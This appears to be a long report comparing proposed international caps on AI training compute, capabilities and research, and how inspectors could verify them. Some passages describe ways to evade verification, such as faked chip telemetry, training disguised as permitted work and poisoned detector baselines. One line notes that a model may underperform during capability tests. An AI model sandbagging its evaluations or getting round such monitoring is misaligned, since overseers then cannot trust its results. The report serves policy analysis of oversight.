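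The draft also compares its training limit with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. This comparison is looser, because yield accounts for much of a warhead's destructiveness, while compute is only one of the things that determine a model's capability. Weapon designers could also predict yield fairly well. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low to leave a margin for error.

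Some advocates of AI caps would prefer to limit what a trained system can do. They reject this as unworkable because they want the limit to apply before training, when no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. By contrast, the INF Treaty negotiators could wait for a flight test, because a single test of a banned missile did little harm and the owner could still destroy the missile.

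Capability still plays a small part in the draft. If a monitored run produces worrying capabilities, the coalition's technical body can order the developer to pause. The head of that body can also change the compute thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, when waiting would be dangerous. The United States and China must both approve keeping the change for longer.

### Thresholds a thousand times apart

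*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification and leave the threshold unspecified. The four that set a threshold, all from 2025, are Scher and colleagues' draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

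| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Hardware banned above | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
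| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

"Regulated" means monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft and licensing in the other two. Miotti and Aguirre state their hardware limits in operations per second, and the table gives them in H100s, counting each H100 as 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The loosest proposed ban on training has a compute threshold a thousand times higher than the strictest. DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' limit, but its training used less than a third of the compute that Al Ramiah's would allow and about a three-hundredth of what Miotti's or Aguirre's would. The submarine limits that delegations suggested in 1932 differed by little more than a factor of three. Those differences mostly followed naval interests, whereas the disagreement over AI thresholds probably has more to do with how little anyone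 knows about when training becomes dangerous, and with how much risk each author would accept.

Nearly all of these numbers are qualitative limits, since they apply to each training run or each group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found a cap on chip production in only two of the eight proposals, those of Scher and Al Ramiah. Most proposed AI treaties therefore use compute as their unit but set no ceiling on each country's total. This avoids an argument over national shares, but most of them also lack a direct limit on how much research takes place.

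### Limits on research itself

A compute threshold limits capabilities only if training methods don't improve much, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Their draft covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The coalition's technical body would classify such research as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

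Part of the proposal would work like a test ban. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, so researchers could not legally try a new method at scale. But they could try it in smaller runs without approval, and some methods may not need a larger test.

The ban on teaching and publishing goes further than any of the arms treaties. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are mostly national secrecy laws, such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments.

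The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. This resembles the general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers things nobody has invented yet. It has a similar weakness, because someone has to judge where a line of research is heading, and experts may disagree in good faith.

A milder research cap would apply only when research becomes risky. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. In August the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the idea and suggested that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to serving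 customers, developing applications or making AI safer.

IFP proposes no figures and leaves open whether the thresholds should depend on how fast the research goes or on the capabilities it aims for. It expects that AI could still improve much faster under such a system than it does today, so the proposal resembles a speed limit more than the freeze on launchers in SALT I.

### A pause at a level of capability

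The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a long pause that begins when AI reaches a certain level of capability. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

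*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments first declare their computing hardware and halt all new training runs. After long negotiations, they let training resume on condition that companies publish their methods, though not the models themselves. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stage. The two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. They then use vast numbers of these systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

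Although the ceiling concerns capability, the governments enforce it through hardware. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. START I had counting rules, but Plan A has no equivalent for converting a number of chips into a level of capability. Each government learns from the audits what the other is training, and the two then have to agree on whether it is too dangerous.

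*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, argues that this leaves out half of the agreement, because the plan has no procedure for settling disputes about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators find it acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and invited others to suggest a better one.

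*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, is more hopeful. It describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal and predicts that open research would help scientists agree on which practices are dangerous. Anyone could then see whether companies had stopped using them. The arms control record supports both sides. Shared measurements helped end the dispute over Soviet nuclear yields because it was mostly about facts, but more facts would probably not have settled the 1932 dispute over submarines.

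Plan A also includes limits on compute and research. According to the summary accompanying *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, nations hold growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute allowances. A list of more immediate policies includes a rule that companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. A company with a million H100s could use 200,000 for research, and 400,000 if it doubled its hardware. The rule limits research to a share of a total that can grow, much as the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's.

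Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a different mix of caps. One objected that researchers would still be free to share ideas that make training more efficient. An author answered that restricting what researchers say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let methods improve at the slower pace this would allow, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

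*AI 2040* also considers halting AI progress altogether, which it calls Plan S, but rejects this partly because of arms control history. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes its argument that treaties can't last forever and that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years. It says a complete halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and it prefers to use that time to develop AI under supervision. The record is more mixed, since the Biological Weapons Convention and the limit on nuclear test yields are both still in force. But the convention has survived without inspections, and Plan A would not accept a treaty that lacked them.

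If Plan A collapsed, the chips built while it was in force would make the renewed race faster. The proposed remedy is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the plan collapsed, each owner would then destroy its chips rather than lose them. New START had no comparable remedy for the warheads each side kept in storage.

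### Would a capability cap need an end date?

A limit on AI may become unnecessary if researchers learn to build powerful systems safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how an agreement should deal with this, and uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition under which the parties would raise the limit. A compute limit needs one because compute is only a proxy for danger, and a large training run may one day be safe.

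Finke believes that a limit on the dangerous capabilities themselves could work without relaxation conditions. His examples are AI systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large part of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. The two open-ended arms control bans, the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, offer some support for this idea because they applied to what the weapons could do.

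However, the argument holds only for capabilities that would be dangerous in any circumstances. An AI system that can do most intellectual work might be too dangerous now but acceptable once people know how to control it. Plan A pauses capability increases at roughly this level until its safety conditions are met, so its cap does need a relaxation condition. A ban on germ weapons doesn't need one because nobody expects germ weapons to become safe.

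Finke chooses a compute limit anyway, because compliance is easier to verify. Nobody has yet defined capability levels precisely enough to prevent developers from getting around them. Governments would also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. He recommends a five-year compute limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

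Under Finke's plan, a state could also leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, when battleships took years to build. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could catch up, and cites the Washington treaty's relative success. That success had limits, since Japan ended the treaty on the earliest possible date.

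### Where governments stand

No government is known to have accepted an international cap on AI capabilities, AI research or compute. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to draw up guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement. China's top diplomat had said in June that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor. Such an organisation could host negotiations, but creating it would not impose any limits on AI.

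The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to dozens of countries. These export controls limit other countries' compute but not America's, so they resemble the West's Cold War embargo on technology for the Communist bloc more than they resemble an arms control treaty.

Several leaders of AI companies have shown more interest than governments in managing the pace of AI development. IFP reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested they would support it. Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Charles Evans Hughes also offered American cuts first in 1921, but on the condition that Britain and Japan made cuts too.

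## Can compliance with each AI cap be checked?

Inspectors could probably check a cap on very large amounts of compute, because only a few companies can make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Small clusters are much harder to find. A capability cap is harder to check, because inspectors can test a model only after developers have trained it, and a test can miss some of what the model can do. Research is the hardest to monitor, since much of it needs few chips and looks like ordinary software work. There is not yet an international system for checking any of these caps.

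### Counting the chips

Some tools for checking a compute cap are already in use. Companies keep production and sales records, and satellites can spot large data centres. Engineers can check a chip's location remotely, but no law requires it. Researchers have tested ways to monitor what a chip is doing, but so far only in experiments.

New chips are the easiest to track. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could register each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Building a secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible at present. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

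Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific data centres, although it looked only for large sites. A treaty would require owners to declare where the rest are.

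Chips also go missing after they are sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team assessed five kinds of location check and found only physical inspection and timed signals, or pings, good enough to use today.

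In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer unless another device could answer in its place. Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

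The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips that the United States exports. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The story relies on the account of Foster, who cosponsors the bill, and Nvidia did not comment.

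In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence legislation. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would allow "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An owner who knew the timetable could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived. An export law also does not cover chips that stay in the country that designed them, but an AI treaty would have to.

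### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The descriptions in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times assume that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at half that speed.

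| H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a small building | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 630 years |

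The strictest caps are the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in just over three weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. Two of the looser proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the same cluster would take 63 years to reach, so inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough to see.

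The satellite detection limit of 10,000 H100s is approximate. It comes from one open study, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of images and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

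Nuclear inspectors have had trouble with hidden sites too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more access, and the stronger system has had no known major failure.

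Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than nuclear verification was. This may not hold for smaller clusters, because AI chips do not emit radiation as uranium and plutonium do, and that radiation helps nuclear inspectors a great deal.

### What are the chips doing?

Developers use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. If a treaty restricted training but allowed developers to run existing models, inspectors at a declared data centre would have to tell the two uses apart.

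The cheapest method uses the chip's own readings of its power use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) applies it to more than 1,400 recordings, including 59 training jobs that the researchers had disguised as other work. But the owner controls the chip's software and could report fake readings or replay old ones, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out. That study instead measures the current in the chip's power supply with the inspector's own sensor.

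Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor on a single Nvidia chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. The software therefore needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second samples of training, including training he had hidden in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds.

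Earlier classifiers, which learned from examples of AI training, had reached 97 or 98 per cent accuracy. But the detection rate of one classifier fell to 43 per cent when training was disguised in a way it had not learned to recognise.

Kimpson's method depends heavily on honest recordings of the permitted work. He set the alarm threshold with 340 samples, or about 28 minutes of recordings. When he added 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds, the software no longer detected one of the disguised training runs at all. It also gave no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to control what the chip was doing while they made the recordings.

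The method has not been tried at scale either. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the detector against an owner who adjusts the disguise to evade it. The software gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips trigger alarms at once. This would probably still reveal a large training run but might miss a small experiment.

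*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the whole data centre instead of each chip. An inspector would record a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves, and the owner would later have to show, on request, that the declared work matches the fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

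If none of these methods satisfied the inspectors, they could have the chips switched off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. But the owner would lose the use of the chips, so governments would be more likely to accept a treaty if monitoring worked well enough for the chips to stay on.

### Measuring capability

To check a capability cap, inspectors would give a trained model tasks and see how well it did. By then the developer might already have broken the cap. Inspectors could test unfinished versions during training, but they would need access to the run. A large training run is easier to catch in time, because it needs chips and power for as long as it lasts. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve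 as a warning.

The cap would also need a definition that inspectors could test. AI companies already set thresholds for AI research skill in their safety policies, and Chan and colleagues quote two. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of past progress into one. OpenAI's is AI that helps as much as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career assistant would. Both thresholds describe an effect on a company's research, which an inspector could not measure by testing the model alone.

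Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, gives a more measurable example in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026): an agreement might require that code make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would need a reliable way to confirm which data the developer used, and no such method is ready yet.

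A high test score shows that a model has a capability, but a low score does not rule it out, because results depend on the model's tools, its instructions and how long it may work. Daley points out that giving a reasoning model more running time can add new capabilities without further training. A model could therefore pass an inspection and exceed the cap a few months later, once users had found better ways to run it. A model may also perform below its ability during a test. Scher says that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

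Rare successes make this worse. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. Inspectors who ran 100 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes. A user who could run 10,000 attempts would expect about ten successes.

Tests can also overstate ability, for example when a model has seen the questions in its training data, and they go out of date. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests, so they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. One alternative is to rate tasks by how long they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues report that the best model then available succeeded on 80 per cent of tasks that took expert programmers an hour and ten minutes. This scale has no obvious maximum, but the results still depend on which tasks the testers choose, and most existing tests of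 AI research cover only software engineering.

Governments could borrow a rule from SALT II, which counted every missile of a type as MIRVed once its owner had tested one with MIRVs. A model would count as having a capability once any tester had demonstrated it. This rule would settle many disputes over conflicting test results, but it would discourage developers from testing their own models thoroughly.

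Scher gives tests a smaller role. If the rules have frozen both compute and research, capabilities should stop rising, so an unexplained improvement would be a reason to investigate. Inspectors would still need access to the model, so tests would not help with a secret project.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher lists 28 measures for checking limits on research. He leaves open which research a treaty would prohibit.

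| What the measures target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Mostly established methods, but lie detection is unreliable |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Mixed: signed statements are easy, automated review needs more work |
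| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models read and write | Most need considerable research first |
| Spread of AI that can do research | 3 | Limits on developing or sharing such models, protection of methods and data | Partly possible now, but companies' security would not stop a determined state |

He acknowledges that five of the measures, including all three in the last row, are not verification in the usual sense. They would make violations less likely without revealing them.

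Many of the others have working precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors on site since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, although none has ever done so.

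Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and of what AI systems write, because software could report a violation without showing an inspector the rest of the organisation's work. But inspectors would have to be sure that the software reviewed everything and nobody had tricked it.

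He also sees particular value in reviewing the code for large training runs. Suppose a secret team uses a few hidden chips to discover a better training method. To get the full benefit, the team would want a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors there could look for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. They would not catch the original research, but they could stop the team from using the method on monitored chips.

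Probably only tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, which makes them easier to watch. Scher also thinks most researchers would obey a ban. He estimates that frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

Automation would weaken these checks. If AI systems could do the research on their own, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people would know about it and be able to report it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. But inspectors could monitor AI systems continuously with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is uncertain how well countries could verify limits on research.

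### How many chips does research need?

A compute cap would also restrict research if developing new ideas required many chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used in the paper that introduced each one. Researchers developed about half of them with less hardware than eight H100 chips.

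One of the 36 was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. Eight H100s at half speed could do that in under three hours. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the researchers would not have needed to declare their chips or ask for approval.

It also matters whether a cap limits operations or hardware. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, often because they made existing calculations more efficient and needed only short runs. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap on operations would hardly have affected that experiment, but a limit of eight H100s would have stopped it.

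These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers short of chips would probably use them more carefully, so they might have managed with less. He also left out methods that closed companies keep secret, and improvements made after a model's main training.

The compute used for a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research. However, the trend reflects what researchers used when chips were plentiful, which may be more than they needed.

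The best argument that a compute cap would slow research is that the value of some innovations becomes clear only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimate that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could explain.

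Researchers do not necessarily need a large cluster to discover such a method. The Transformer was already far ahead at the lower level, and Gundlach and colleagues measured its growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, tiny by today's standards.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models instead of more training data. Later studies found this advice wrong, partly because the experiments behind it were too small. Scher cites AI developers who say many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. A compute cap would therefore probably do more to stop researchers from confirming which ideas work at scale than to stop them from having ideas.

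### Research or customer service?

AI companies use the same chips for research and for customers. A sensor on the power supply may distinguish training a model from running it, but using AI to do research also means running a model. An AI agent that writes code for the company's own experiments could look almost identical to one that writes code for a customer, who might be doing AI research too.

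To tell AI research from other uses of a model, inspectors would need to know who was using the model and what it was writing. Many AI companies already scan their models' conversations for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list fairly easily. But it would be difficult to prove to outsiders that the scan covered every chip and that users had not disguised their requests.

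Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including a breakdown of how each company uses its compute. The breakdown separates several stages of training, testing, experiments, the company's own use of its models, and use by customers. If the company's own use grew much faster than customers' use, that could mean AI was taking over more of the research.

Companies track their compute closely to control costs, so they could produce the figures fairly easily. But they would be reluctant to share them, since competitors could learn how much compute they have and how well they use it. Companies also classify their work differently, and because they would collect the figures themselves, they could understate automation. Chan and colleagues suggest outside checks and confidential reports to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. An industry total would protect secrets, but it would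 not show which company had broken a limit.

Misclassifying a small share of its chips could let a company exceed a research cap by a much larger proportion. One rule in *AI 2040* limits research to 20 per cent of a company's compute, so a company with a million H100s could use 200,000 of them for research. If it used all 200,000 and passed off another 50,000 research chips as serving customers, it would have misclassified only 5 per cent of its chips but would be doing research with a quarter more than the rule allowed.

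Another measure is the share of research spending that goes on compute. If a company spends $8 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on research staff and everything else, the share is 80 per cent. A rising share might mean that AI is replacing researchers, or just that chips have become more expensive.

Most of the 14 measures detect automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues also describe a case in which AI does nearly everything but depends on people for one task, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures, so a cap based on them might not take effect when it was most needed.

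### Better monitoring reveals more secrets

Inspectors who know how a company divides its compute also know something about its plans. Arms control has a similar trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets, and Daley argues that AI makes it worse. Better analysis could help inspectors detect more violations, but also infer more from the same data. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could gather its chips for a major project. Data that seem harmless today might reveal more when a rival analyses them with a future AI system.

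Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. A government worried about spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. As a result, a better monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach.

The sensors that inspectors install to detect forbidden training might also help a rival copy a model. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even the numbers inside them.

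Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for a monitoring system to separate the answer inspectors need, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, from everything else they might learn. A promise from inspectors to ignore the rest would not be enough. The country under inspection should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown filterability would work for a whole system against a rival state. It also would not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

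Even a good filter would leave some uncertainty, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both figures were political judgments. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

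Daley therefore wants governments, AI companies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. They would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The precedent is an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for a project that long, so he proposes short, repeated rounds of testing.

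In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust, and say that existing methods vary in maturity. Baker would start with a limited system that inspectors could expand later, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of their long-range ones.

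## How long would a compute cap hold as algorithms improve?

A fixed cap on training compute would probably limit AI capabilities much less within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The cap would then resemble the SALT I ceiling on launchers, which both sides respected while putting more warheads on each missile. Governments could lower the cap to keep pace, but nobody knows how fast they would have to lower it, and compliance with a lower cap is harder to verify.

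### How fast the cap would have to fall

Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year. After t years, a training run at a cap of C operations is as good as a run of this size with the original methods:

C × gᵗ

To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to:

C ÷ gᵗ

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g, the factor by which methods improve each year, that range from 3 to 60. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations and monitors it from 10²². To keep restricting the same capabilities, governments would have to lower the ban to 10²², the original monitoring threshold, after 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year, two years if tenfold, and 1.1 years if sixtyfold.

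The draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100s undeclared. Those chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After a year in which algorithms became ten times more efficient, the same chips could match the results of that run in about ten weeks.

Multiple warheads weakened the limit on missile launchers much more slowly than better algorithms would weaken a compute cap. The Soviet Union took about a decade to put four times as many warheads on its land-based missiles, while algorithms that improve threefold a year would produce a fourfold gain in 15 months. There is also a limit to how many warheads a missile can lift, but nobody knows how little compute a given capability ultimately needs.

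### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. AI companies train models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the company makes it better at particular tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023.

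MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and covers 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of capability, it calculates how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell. The median across the levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate almost fourfold. Its forecast for the following year is a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

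In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He explains that data are scarce because companies often don't reveal how much compute they used, and most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. As a result, fitting trend lines to record-setting models has occasionally produced absurd estimates, such as 30,000 times a year. One of Ho's statistical models assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate.

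Some methods also help more at larger scale, which makes past progress a poor guide to progress under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Their experiments with small training runs could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from methods such as the Transformer, whose advantage grew as companies trained larger models. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, this source of progress would mostly disappear.

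Better training data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of methods and public datasets dating from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds both the data and the model size fixed and finds a factor of about 1.6 per year.

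The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ operations. The last column shows how much the effective compute of a run at an unchanged cap would grow over five years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until the cap must fall to 10²² | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 9.8 | 10× |
| Patel and Han, small runs with better data | 1.9× | 7.3 | 24× |
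| Ho and colleagues, pretraining to 2023 | 3× | 4.2 | 240× |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 2.0 | 100,000× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 | 1 million× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 | 780 million× |

The lowest two rates are probably too low for a treaty to rely on, because they leave out post-training. The highest two may be too high, especially over five years. They track the compute needed to match an existing model, which developers can reduce partly through distillation, or training a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an older model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

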